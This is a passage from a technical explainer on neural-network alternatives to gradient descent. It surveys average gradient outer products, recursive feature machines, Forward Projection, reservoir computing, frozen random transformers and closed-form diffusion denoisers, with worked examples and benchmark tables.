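The patches are nearly twice as accurate as random filters and beat wavelets by 10 points. BagNet, a trained network from 2019 that also works from small patches, scores about 12 points higher than the patch layer with a linear classifier. Networks that combine information from the whole image do much better. ResNet-18, a small trained network from 2016, reaches 89% top-5, and the ResNet-50 that Hua and colleagues trained reached 75.99% top-1. The best networks have exceeded 90% top-1 since 2021, though they were also trained on hundreds of millions or billions of other images. Lower resolution explains only part of the gap, since shrinking the images to 64 pixels typically lowers the accuracy of standard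 networks by 5 to 10%.

Even the 36.0% result depends on gradient descent, which Thiry and colleagues used to train the linear classifier for 60 passes through the data. The classifier in their 64-pixel version has over 12 million weights, while the patches contain only about 221,000 numbers.

### Redrawing the weights of a trained network

A covariance matrix describes a layer more compactly than individual patches of data do. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) tested how well a network works when its weights are random apart from their covariance.

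Suppose a trained layer has four nodes with the weights (2, 2), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−2, −2). The average square of each weight and the average product of the two are both 2.5, so every entry in the covariance matrix is 2.5. New nodes drawn from a normal distribution with this covariance always have two equal weights. Like the old nodes, their outputs depend only on the sum of the inputs, but their weights don't have to match those of any old node.

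In a deep network, redrawing the first layer changes the features that the second layer receives, so the second layer's covariance no longer matches its inputs. Guth and colleagues run the training images through the new first layer and use a singular value decomposition to find the rotation that best aligns its features with the old ones. They rotate the second layer's covariance matrix to match, draw the second layer's weights, and repeat the process for each later layer to produce what they call a rainbow network.

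On CIFAR-10, a trained network with seven hidden layers reached 92% accuracy. Its redrawn version reached 85% with the old classifier rotated into place and 89% with a retrained classifier. The network therefore keeps most of its accuracy when its individual nodes are replaced.

These figures are for the widest network tested, and narrower ones lost more. The network's filters for detecting patterns across the image were fixed wavelets, so training only determined how to combine their outputs. Guth and colleagues say that a single normal distribution couldn't reproduce the variety of spatial filters that standard convolutional networks learn. On ImageNet, the approximation was inadequate at practical widths, perhaps because more individual nodes specialise in recognisable things.

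Rainbow networks still depend on training because their covariances come from trained weights, but they help show what training changes. In this network, gradient descent mostly stretched the random starting weights along a few directions and barely changed each node's position relative to the others. If a statistic of the data could supply those directions and the amount of stretching, training would be unnecessary.

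Guth and colleagues projected trained weights onto the leading principal components of each layer's input, which they can calculate without labels. In the early layers, this kept almost as much accuracy as the best choice of directions, but in deeper layers it kept less. The amount by which the weights stretch the input along these directions still came from training.

### The average gradient outer product

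Principal components show how the inputs vary, but not which variations matter for the answer. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, use a statistic that does. For a fitted function f, let ∇f(x) be the list of its slopes with respect to each input at the example x. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is the average of

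∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

over the training examples. The gradients in gradient descent measure how the loss changes with the weights. These measure how the output changes with the inputs, such as when one pixel gets slightly brighter. One can calculate them for any smooth function, even if it has no weights. The diagonal of the AGOP is large for inputs that strongly affect the output, and its leading eigenvectors are the combinations of inputs that affect it most.

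Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjectured that in each layer of a trained network, the matrix WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP with respect to that layer's inputs. They call this the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer). Apart from scale, WᵀW is also the covariance matrix that rainbow networks use. On four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP was at least 0.97 in the first layer. Across 121 small datasets, the median correlation was above 0.85.

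The AGOP can also show what a network relies on. In one network that detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, the AGOP highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, but doing the same with the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points.

### The recursive feature machine

If trained layers rescale their inputs according to the AGOP, a kernel method can do the same without a network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' recursive feature machine works as follows:

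1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix.
2. Solve a kernel regression that measures the distance between inputs x and z as √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)).
3. Calculate the AGOP of the fitted function.
4. Set M to the AGOP and return to step 2.

Later versions usually set M to the square root of the AGOP. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use the Laplace kernel, which falls exponentially with distance, but the quadratic kernel (xᵀMz)² makes the arithmetic simpler. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) uses the quadratic kernel and a Gaussian kernel.

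Suppose the true answer is the square of the first input, and the second input is irrelevant. The training examples are (1, 1) with target 1 and (2, 1) with target 4. With M equal to the identity and no ridge penalty, the quadratic kernel gives

f(x₁, x₂) = (17x₁² + 6x₁x₂ − 4x₂²) / 19.

This fits both examples exactly, but for the new input (1, 3) it gives −0.05 instead of 1. Its gradients are (2.11, −0.11) at the first example and (3.89, 0.21) at the second. The average of their outer products is

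[9.80 0.30]
[0.30 0.03].

The entry for the first input is about 350 times as large as the one for the second. With this matrix as M, the next regression gives approximately

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9995x₁² + 0.0015x₁x₂ − 0.0010x₂²,

and its answer for (1, 3) is 0.995. One iteration has almost removed the irrelevant input.

However, the rule 3x₁x₂ − 2x₂² also fits both examples, so they don't prove that the second input is irrelevant. If that were the true rule, the correct answer for (1, 3) would be −9, and the second regression would be further from it than the first. The method works when a few directions in the input determine most of the answer and the first fit already depends on them.

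Every regression here has a closed-form solution, and no step uses gradient descent. It is less clear whether the idea required knowledge of trained networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues arrived at it by studying them, but they point out that statisticians already had a method that alternates between estimating a function and using the function's gradients to find the relevant directions.

### Tabular data and modular arithmetic

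Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the recursive feature machine on 121 classification datasets, mostly small tables of measurements.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.37% |
| Laplace kernel with M fixed | 83.76% |
| Neural tangent kernel | 82.70% |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 81.96% |
| Fully connected neural network | 79.37% |

The recursive feature machine beats the neural network by 6 points. The Laplace kernel provides 4.4 of those points without any feature learning, and adapting M adds the other 1.6. The whole test took 40 minutes, compared with 5 hours for the neural networks. On a second benchmark, the method generally did better than boosted trees, two transformers and a ResNet. It used 3,600 hours of computation, compared with 20,000 for each of the others.

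The method can also learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Neural networks trained on part of the addition table often fit that part long before they can answer the remaining sums, a delay known as grokking. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes the same delay in recursive feature machines. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with addition modulo 61. After 75 iterations of training on half of the possible sums, the method answered all the others correctly.

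The resulting M consists of blocks in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, so it treats every position on the clock alike. Many matrices have this pattern, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues suggest that almost any random one of them would work.

Grokking therefore doesn't require gradient descent. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had seen something similar in photographs of trucks and airplanes where the colour of a small star in one corner indicated the correct label. The kernel regression fitted the training images perfectly from the start, but test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% over the iterations as M came to emphasise the star.

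The method also has limits. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies it because the original falls behind neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data. According to *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026), an iteration can reveal a relevant direction only if the previous kernel fit already depends on it. Otherwise almost none of the AGOP lies along that direction, even with gradients averaged over unlimited new inputs. But the first fit doesn't have to be accurate. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that the AGOP can identify all the relevant directions when the fit has learned only the simplest part of the function.

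A different problem arises when some inputs determine which of the others to use. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) analyses a task in which the first half of the inputs places each example in one of many clusters, and in each cluster the answer depends on a different input from the second half. Within a cluster, small changes to the first half don't affect the answer, so the gradient with respect to those inputs is zero. The AGOP of the true function therefore discards the information about which cluster an example belongs to. A neural network can handle this task by using different nodes for different clusters.

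### Does the AGOP describe trained layers?

The recursive feature machine could work well even if trained networks don't follow the ansatz. Since 2025, several papers have questioned whether the ansatz is correct.

The AGOP depends only on the function a network computes, but many different sets of weights can compute the same function. The earlier chain of two nodes has an AGOP of 36 whether it multiplies by 2 and then 3 or by 1 and then 6, but the square of the first weight is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. So the ansatz can be true only if training favours particular weights.

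In linear networks, weight decay favours the smallest sum of squared weights, which in this example makes both weights √6. The square of the first weight is then 6, which is the square root of the AGOP. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that with L linear layers, WᵀW in the first layer converges to the AGOP raised to the power 1/L if training includes weight decay. Without weight decay, the formula holds throughout training if the layers start out balanced in a similar way. The square root is therefore correct only for two layers.

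With nonlinear layers, the match can fail. Tansley and colleagues consider the function that adds two inputs after replacing negative values with zero. A network with two ReLU nodes can represent it in only one way, apart from rescaling, with one node for each input. WᵀW is then the identity matrix. If the inputs are equally likely to be positive or negative, the AGOP is

[0.5 0.25]
[0.25 0.5].

The off-diagonal entries appear because both inputs affect the output when both are positive. No power of this matrix is proportional to the identity, but the mismatch is mild: the cosine similarity between the identity and the square root of the AGOP is 0.97. The example shows that the ansatz is not an exact law, though it may still hold approximately.

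Boix-Adsera and colleagues found a much larger mismatch. They trained a network on the function 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, but used the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0), for all but one in 100,000 examples. At that point the output changes only with the first two inputs, so they account for almost all of the AGOP. The network still needs larger weights for the last two inputs, because their product has a coefficient 50 times as large and a few examples depend on it. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP was below 0.068, though real datasets are rarely this lopsided.

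They propose replacing the ansatz with a formula that has to hold once training with weight decay has converged. At that point, the slope of the loss with respect to W, including the penalty, is zero. Multiplying this condition by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) × the sum over n examples of gh ᵀ,

where h is the input to the layer, g is the slope of the loss with respect to h, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The earlier ridge example with λ = 1 satisfies a version of this in which the loss is a sum instead of an average. The weight is 0.733, the sum of gh is −0.538, and 0.733² is 0.538.

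In the lopsided example, the formula had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with WᵀW. It generally correlated better than the AGOP with the layers of five-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But its correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end, so it doesn't describe how the features develop. It also can't provide the weights before training, because g and h depend on the trained network.

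Boix-Adsera and colleagues also used their formula in place of the AGOP in the recursive feature machine. Average accuracy on 120 of the tabular datasets was 85.2% with their formula and 85.1% with the AGOP, and both versions solved the modular arithmetic task. For many kernels, the two statistics add up the same terms with slightly different multipliers, which would explain why they usually agree. But the two versions used different matrices to solve the arithmetic task, so a high score is weak evidence that a trained network uses either statistic.

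Two papers continued the dispute in 2026. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* reports ReLU networks in which 83 to 90% of the AGOP but only 29 to 50% of the squared weights lay in the relevant directions. The two shares would be equal if WᵀW were proportional to the AGOP. The paper didn't test the square root of the AGOP, which would probably narrow the gap because it reduces the dominance of the largest eigenvalues. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* returns to the problem that different weights can compute the same function. In the task it studies, gradient descent aligns individual nodes with the relevant direction, although other arrangements would fit just as well and have exactly the same AGOP.

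The ansatz now looks like a good approximation for many ordinary networks, with a power that depends on the architecture. We can't use it to determine what each node does, and it may not hold for a new kind of network or dataset.

### Solving for one layer at a time

The basic recursive feature machine only learns a weighting of the original inputs. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes a deep version that works in rounds. Each round fits a kernel model, transforms the data by the AGOP, and applies a layer of random features. The result is the input to the next round.

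Other methods solve directly for each layer's weights. Least squares needs a target, but the labels are targets only for the network's final output. In *Deep Layer-wise Networks Have Closed-Form Weights* (Wu, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022), each layer's weights are the sums of its inputs over each class, so a network for cats and dogs compares every image with the sum of the cats and the sum of the dogs. A Gaussian kernel supplies the activation function. Wu and colleagues prove that with suitable kernel widths, adding layers brings a measure of class separation as close as desired to its maximum. The proof requires only that no two identical examples have different labels, but it covers just the training examples and doesn't show that the network will classify new ones correctly. They also found that another choice of weights, based on eigenvectors, needed fewer layers and did better on new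 data.

O’Shea and Rajendran (2026), in *Closed-form feedback-free learning with forward projection*, invent a target for every hidden node. If a is the input to a layer and y is the label, the targets are

sign(aQ) + sign(yU),

where Q and U are fixed random matrices. Suppose that for one node, the label part is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The input part is +1 or −1 depending on which side of a random boundary the image falls. The target is therefore 2 for cats on one side, −2 for dogs on the other, and 0 for the rest. Ridge regression finds the weights that best predict this target from a. The method, called Forward Projection, then applies the activation function and repeats the process for the next layer.

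Without the input part, every node's target would depend only on the label. With ten classes, even a layer of 1,000 nodes would have at most ten independent targets, and it would lose most of the information about the image. Without the label part, the nodes would only imitate random features.

O’Shea and Rajendran compared the method with three others in networks of the same design:

| Task | Random hidden layers | Layer-by-layer gradient descent | Forward Projection | Backpropagation |
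|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% | 83.1% | 86.3% | 88.4% |
| Promoters (stretches of DNA that switch on genes) | 72.2% | 79.7% | 81.8% | 87.4% |
| Heart attacks in electrocardiograms | 83.4% | 86.1% | 86.5% | 94.9% |
| Airplanes and cars from CIFAR-10 | 75.9% | not reported | 83.5% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.6% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 54.8% |

Forward Projection beats random hidden layers on all four tasks, by up to 10 points, so the computed layers contain useful features. It roughly matches layer-by-layer gradient descent on two tasks and beats it on the other two. Backpropagation outperforms Forward Projection on all four, by 2 to 8 points. The fourth task used a small transformer, so the method isn't limited to older architectures.

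The CIFAR-10 scores are low even for backpropagation, partly because O'Shea and Rajendran didn't use augmentation. Thiry and colleagues' single layer of 2,048 patches still reached about 80% without augmentation, though with a trained classifier. A good choice of architecture and encoding can therefore matter much more than solving for the weights of several layers.

Forward Projection did best with very few examples. O'Shea and Rajendran trained networks on chest X-rays and retinal scans, with between 5 and 50 images per class. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which for two classes is the chance that a network scores a random diseased case higher than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 50%. With ten X-rays per class, Forward Projection reached 76.6% and backpropagation 59.7%. Forward Projection had the highest score on both tasks with up to 40 images per class, but on images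 of airplanes and cars, backpropagation was ahead even with small samples. When examples are few, networks are often trained on other images first, but none of the networks in these tests were.

The method is also fast, because it needs only one pass through the data. For a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 nodes on Fashion-MNIST, it took 0.34 seconds, while backpropagation took 22.4 seconds. Unlike exact kernel regression, it doesn't need more memory for more examples, because it can add up XᵀX and XᵀY one batch at a time. But the computation needed to solve for a layer grows with the cube of its width, which could be a problem for very wide networks. O’Shea and Rajendran say that closed-form solutions remain difficult for recurrent networks, which feed their own output back in as input.

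## Reservoir computing and other frozen random networks

The weights of a recurrent network are hard to solve for because each state depends on the one before it. Reservoir computing avoids this problem by fixing the recurrent weights at random values and solving only for the readout weights. It resembles random features, except that a reservoir's features also depend on past inputs, so it can process sequences such as text or a series of measurements.

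Herbert Jaeger introduced the echo state network in 2001. A year later, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues published the liquid state machine, a similar network whose nodes communicate in brief pulses, like brain cells. The name compares the network to water, whose ripples carry traces of stones that fell in earlier. Recurrent networks were difficult to train at the time because gradients tend to shrink toward zero as they pass back through many time steps. Both designs avoid this problem because their recurrent part, called the reservoir, is frozen and doesn't need those gradients.

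### The echo state network

At each time step, an echo state network updates its node values r from the current input u:

r(t + 1) = (1 − α) r(t) + α tanh(A r(t) + B u(t) + b).

A contains the recurrent weights, B the input weights and b the biases, all random and fixed. The leak rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far each node moves toward its new value in one step, so a reservoir with α = 0.1 reacts slowly. The designer scales A to give it a chosen spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. The output is W r(t), and ridge regression gives the readout W in closed form from the recorded node values and the targets.

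A reservoir should have the echo state property, meaning that its node values eventually depend only on the inputs and not on its starting state. For example, a single node without the tanh or the leak might halve its old value at each step and add the input. Two copies that start at 0 and 8 and receive the same inputs would then differ by less than 0.01 after ten steps. If the node multiplied its old value by 1.1 instead, they would differ by about 21. In a linear reservoir without a leak, the property holds if the spectral radius is below 1. With tanh nodes this is only a rule of thumb, and in practice people search for settings that work.

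Because old inputs fade, a reservoir's memory is limited. Jaeger's linear memory capacity measures this memory in a reservoir fed independent random numbers. For each delay, a separate readout estimates the input from that many steps ago. The capacity is the sum, over all delays, of the squared correlation between the estimated and actual inputs. For the node that halves its value, the squared correlations are 0.75 for the latest input, 0.19 for the one before it, 0.05 for the one before that, and so on, adding up to exactly 1.

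The capacity can't exceed the number of nodes, N. A linear readout can only combine N node values, so its possible outputs form a space of at most N dimensions. Independent inputs are uncorrelated, like directions at right angles. Each squared correlation is the share of one direction that lies within this space, and the shares can't add up to more than N. In *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing*, Kleyko, Kymn and Frady (2025) predict the memory capacity and accuracy of many kinds of echo state network, including nonlinear ones. They also use their theory to design a readout that needs no training.

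### Forecasting a chaotic series

A standard test is a model of convection that Edward Lorenz published in 1963, whose state consists of three numbers, x, y and z. To forecast it with a reservoir:

1. Feed in the observed series and record the node values after each step.
2. Discard the first part of the record, the warm-up, in which the node values still depend on where they started.
3. Solve for the readout that best predicts each observation from the node values just before it arrives.
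4. Warm the network up again on recent observations, then feed its own predictions back in as inputs.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. In Lorenz's model they grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 1.1 time units, a period called the Lyapunov time, so an error of 0.1% becomes as large as the signal after about seven Lyapunov times. A good model can still reproduce the overall shape of the motion, known as the attractor, after it can no longer predict the system's state.

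In 2004 Jaeger and Harald Haas reported predicting a standard chaotic series 2,400 times more accurately than earlier techniques. In 2018 Jaideep Pathak and colleagues extended the method to chaotic systems spread over space, using many reservoirs in parallel, each predicting one region. These results made reservoirs a popular forecasting tool in physics and raised the question of what the random network contributed.

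### Delayed inputs in place of a reservoir

In *Next Generation Reservoir Computing*, Gauthier, Bollt and colleagues (2021) removed the random network. For Lorenz's model they used 28 features: a constant, the current and previous values of x, y and z, and the 21 products of any two of those six values (including squares). Ridge regression on these features predicts how much each variable will change in the next step.

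Solving for the readout from 400 observations took less than 10 milliseconds. The forecasts were good for about five Lyapunov times, comparable to those of an optimised reservoir with hundreds or thousands of nodes, and the model also reproduced the attractor. It needed only two warm-up observations, whereas a typical reservoir needs at least 1,000 for the same task.

This works because a reservoir produces much the same features in a scrambled form. Suppose a linear node has the value u(t) + 0.5u(t − 1). Its square is

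u(t)² + u(t)u(t − 1) + 0.25u(t − 1)²,

which is a mixture of products of delayed inputs. Other nodes contain other mixtures, and the readout can combine them to isolate the products it needs. Bollt had already proved that a linear reservoir with a polynomial readout is mathematically equivalent to a regression on delayed inputs and their products. In the usual design, the tanh supplies the nonlinearity instead.

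For Lorenz's model, then, the random network contributes memory and products, and a short list of features can supply both. As with the one-weight slope, the solution depends on the data only through averages, in this case averages of products of at most four measurements. Randomness may not help even when a reservoir is used. According to *Minimal Deterministic Echo State Networks Outperform Random Reservoirs in Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2025), simple reservoirs with no random weights do better than random ones.

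Lorenz's equations, however, contain only the three variables and the products xy and xz, so the 28 features include every term. Gauthier and colleagues also tested an electronic circuit whose equations contain a non-polynomial function. They used 62 features, made of delayed inputs and products of three of these, which again worked well. But they chose the features after noticing a symmetry in the circuit's behaviour, so this test also relied on knowledge of the system.

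### The magnetic pendulum

Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, found a much harder case. An iron pendulum swings above three magnets and eventually comes to rest over one of them. A tiny change in where the pendulum starts can change which magnet it stops over.

Even when ordinary 300-node reservoirs were tuned for a single path and had to reproduce only that path, they failed unless the warm-up lasted almost until the pendulum no longer had enough energy to escape its final magnet. By then, little was left to predict. Doubling the number of nodes didn't help.

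Regression on delayed inputs needs almost no warm-up, but its success on the magnetic pendulum depended on the features. With polynomials, many predicted paths diverged to infinity. With 1,000 bell-shaped functions of position, similar in form to the magnetic force, predictions of the final magnet were correct for 53.4% of starting points, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With the exact force terms from the pendulum's equations, accuracy was 98.6%, but it fell below 50% when the assumed positions of the magnets were shifted by about 1% of the distance between them.

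All of these models predicted the next step in the training data almost perfectly. But when a model runs on its own predictions, tiny errors accumulate and can send the pendulum to the wrong magnet. A low next-step loss is therefore poor evidence that a model will get the outcome right. More training data doesn't necessarily fix this. *How more data can hurt* (2024) describes cases with the same pendulum where extra data made the regression unstable, and reports that a stronger ridge penalty or added noise helps.

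*Learning Beyond Experience* (Norton, Zhang and Girvan, 2025), a later paper Zhang worked on, partly addresses the warm-up problem. A reservoir with 2,500 nodes learned from 100 separate paths instead of one. After a warm-up of 100 observations, it predicted the right magnet for 67% of new starting points, compared with 47% for guessing whichever magnet was nearest when the warm-up ended. All the training paths had ended at the same magnet, so the reservoir had inferred the other two. On a simpler system with two resting points, a 75-node reservoir also found the one missing from its training data, but failed to when all the training paths started close to the other.

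Norton and colleagues suggest that the closed-form readout may itself help here, because ridge regression favours small weights and therefore simple solutions. They leave a mathematical explanation to later work.

### Reservoirs against trained networks

The pendulum studies mostly compare reservoirs with other computed models. Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut (2026), in *CogScale*, compared them with trained networks on 14 artificial tasks, each in a small and a medium version. The trained models included the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, as well as Mamba and transformers. They had up to 100,000 trainable weights and the reservoirs up to about 10,000. These are the lowest errors that each type reached (mean squared error for forecasting, and the share of wrong answers for the rest):

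| Task | Echo state network | LSTM | Mamba | Decoder-only transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic forecasting, medium | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Copying a sequence, small | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Copying a sequence, medium | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Copying only marked symbols, medium | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sorting, medium | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The reservoir matches or beats the trained networks at forecasting and at copying short sequences. It does badly on longer sequences and when it has to select or rearrange symbols. Limited memory capacity is a likely reason. A reservoir has to hold the whole sequence in its node values, while a transformer can access every symbol. Because its weights are fixed, the reservoir also can't learn to ignore unmarked symbols, so they take up memory.

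With very few trainable weights, reservoirs can make far fewer errors than trained networks. In one task, the network reads a short description of a scene and identifies the objects, colours and positions in it. On the small version, reservoirs with about 1,000 trainable weights had an average error of 1%, while the trained networks had errors of 23 to 70%. The amount of data also matters, as the medium tasks come with more examples. Mamba's lowest error at copying marked symbols fell from 0.21 on the small version to 0.00 on the harder one. As with Forward Projection, the computed method seems to do best when examples are scarce.

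These comparisons probably favor the reservoir somewhat. Bendi-Ouis and colleagues searched thousands of reservoir settings for each task but tried only five learning rates for the trained networks. They also matched models by their number of trainable weights, which excludes the reservoir's random weights.

Large transformers can also have trouble with chaotic series. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) reports that Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecasting model, does well over short periods but loses the shape of the attractor in long forecasts.

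### Reservoir language models

Text requires much more selection than a chaotic series does. Köster and Uchida (2025), in *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model*, used 9 million characters of Shakespeare and asked models to predict the next character from the previous 32. With 59 possible characters, uniform guessing would give a loss of 4.08. The lowest test losses, for models with up to about 155,000 trainable weights, were:

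| Model | Loss | Perplexity per character |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.67 | 5.3 |
| Reservoir with an attention readout | 1.73 | 5.6 |
| Reservoir with a linear readout | 2.01 | 7.5 |

The plain reservoir captures much of the structure of the text but is clearly worse than the transformer. The attention readout, which uses a small trained network to choose new readout weights for each reservoir state, closes most of the gap. This suggests that the plain reservoir mainly lacked a way to treat its features differently in different contexts, which the trained network's hidden layer provided.

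Köster and Uchida trained all of these readouts by gradient descent rather than solving for them directly, because the usual loss for text isn't squared error and ridge regression takes a lot of computation with so many examples. The matched sizes are also misleading, because the largest plain reservoir, with 2,600 nodes, has a recurrent matrix with 6.8 million entries in addition to its 153,459 trainable weights. The comparison didn't include an n-gram table, which would have been a useful baseline.

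### Transformers with frozen random layers

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the interior of a transformer at its random starting weights and trained only the embeddings and the readout. On four tasks, two-layer transformers of width 1,024 had these median accuracies:

| Task | Everything trained | Embeddings and readout trained | Only readout trained |
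|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Looking up a value given earlier | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Checking that parentheses balance | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The network in the last column is equivalent to a reservoir, and it fails on three of the four tasks. Training the embeddings improves the results because it changes the input to the frozen layers. Zhong and Andreas found that trained embeddings confine the network's activity to a few directions in which the random layers happen to compute the right answer. For modular addition the embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks, so a circle in the embeddings isn't evidence that the layers above have learned anything.

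A narrow random network offers fewer such directions. At width 16, random transformers reached 1.3% accuracy on modular addition, while fully trained ones reached 97.2%. Random transformers were also bad at storing arbitrary facts. After training on random key-value pairs, they recalled 4.5% of them, compared with 80.5% for fully trained transformers, and they stored far less information even per trainable weight.

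On TinyStories, a random transformer with about 10 million trainable weights reached a loss of 2.64, or a perplexity of 14. Full training reached a loss of 1.35, or a perplexity of 3.9. A fully trained transformer with 0.7 million weights did about as well as the random one. The random model's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense. Adding more random layers didn't improve the loss.

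*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) proves that a wide enough random transformer without feed-forward layers can, with the right embeddings, exactly imitate any narrower one with the same numbers of layers and heads. The embeddings in effect store the other model's weights, and the random layers read them out. Success with a frozen random interior is therefore weaker evidence about the random layers than it seems, because the trained embeddings can specify the computation.

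The width that their proof requires grows exponentially with depth. A width of 1,280 is enough to imitate a model with two layers, two heads per layer, 64-dimensional heads and 128-dimensional inputs. For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads and 768-dimensional inputs, the same formula gives a width of about 8 quadrillion. Any method that copies the 12-layer model's attention patterns would need a width of at least about 3 million. Random transformers may therefore be limited to shallow calculations in practice, although the proof doesn't rule out a method that needs less width than its own.

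Freezing fewer weights hurts performance much less. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze only the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each position gives to the others, and trained everything else. The loss on Wikipedia text was 3.07, compared with 2.78 for full training, and the loss on educational web pages was 3.16, compared with 3.05. Attention could still adapt because the trained layers changed the vectors that the frozen matrices compared. When they replaced attention with a fixed random mixture of positions that did not depend on the text, the Wikipedia loss rose to 3.73 and accuracy at looking up earlier values fell to 11%, from 97% with frozen queries and keys.

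The feed-forward layers matter more than the queries and keys for storing facts. In Dong and colleagues' memorisation test, a fully trained model recalled every pair, one with frozen queries and keys recalled 69%, and one with frozen feed-forward layers recalled 19%. Freezing the feed-forward layers left about half as many trainable weights as full training, but that explains only part of the drop in recall.

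A frozen interior can also work much better if it comes from a trained model. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six random layers with six layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B. One task was to predict a row of cells in which each cell turns on if exactly one of its neighbours was on. The random layers never did better than guessing in 50,000 training steps, with errors of 0.47 and 0.49 in two runs, while Gemma's layers had an error of 0.25. The random layers also did worse on copying and addition, where even an LSTM with the same number of trainable weights beat them. Training on text had evidently made Gemma's layers useful for tasks that involve no text.

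In all of these transformers, gradient descent still trains at least the outer layers. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can work without gradient descent, even if its embeddings and readout are also random. A suitable prompt makes the network reproduce a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts a weighted average of known answers, with more weight on examples that resemble the new input. Softmax attention computes the same kind of average. The data enter only through the prompt, not the weights. However, the estimator is a simple kernel method, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the accuracy of a trained transformer.

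## Image generators computed from their training images

A weighted average like the Nadaraya–Watson estimator is also the exact solution to the training task of many image generators. These generators, called diffusion models, apply a denoiser, usually a neural network, many times. In training, the network receives photographs with random noise added to every pixel and estimates the originals, with squared error as the loss. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, moves part of the way toward the denoiser's estimate, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels until the image is clean.

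In a simple version that adds no randomness after the starting noise, halving the noise level means moving the image halfway to the estimate. The same starting noise then always gives the same image, so researchers can compare two generators image by image.

### The ideal denoiser

For a finite set of training images, the best possible denoiser has a closed form. Suppose that a noisy image x came from training image xᵢ with probability wᵢ. The expected squared error of an estimate D is the sum of wᵢ|D − xᵢ|² over all the training images, and setting its slope to zero gives

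D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

So the best estimate is an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each one is to be the original. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, each weight is proportional to

e^(−|x − xᵢ|²/2σ²),

and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the dataset is just the numbers +1 and −1. Their weights are then in the ratio e^(x/σ²) to e^(−x/σ²), and the average is

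D(x) = (e^(x/σ²) − e^(−x/σ²)) / (e^(x/σ²) + e^(−x/σ²)) = tanh(x/σ²).

At x = 0.5, this gives 0.46 when σ is 1 and 0.96 when σ is 0.5. With a lot of noise, 0.5 could easily have come from either number, but with less noise it almost certainly came from +1.

If the generator starts at 0.5 with σ = 1 and repeatedly halves the noise, the value moves to 0.48, 0.72 and 0.86, and continues toward 1. Every positive start ends at +1 and every negative start at −1, so this generator can only copy its training data.

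The denoiser with the lowest possible training loss also copies its training images when they are photographs. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe the copying as a feedback loop. When the picture is slightly closer to one training image than to the others, the denoiser gives that image more weight, which pulls the picture closer still. This denoiser is therefore useless for making new pictures. Trained diffusion models sometimes copy too, but they mostly produce new images, so any originality must come from not reaching the lowest loss.

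This failure is surprisingly consistent. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) points out that separately trained networks often turn the same starting noise into nearly identical pictures, even if they have different architectures or trained on different parts of a dataset. Random noise in the training targets doesn't seem to be the cause either, since networks trained directly on the closed-form solution generalise as well as ordinary ones or better, according to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026). A different formula may therefore describe what the networks compute.

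### Local patches and shift symmetry

To find this formula, Kamb and Ganguli started from two restrictions that convolutional networks have. The first is locality, which means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. The second is shift symmetry (equivariance), which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same filters at every position. They solved for the denoiser with the lowest loss among those that obey both.

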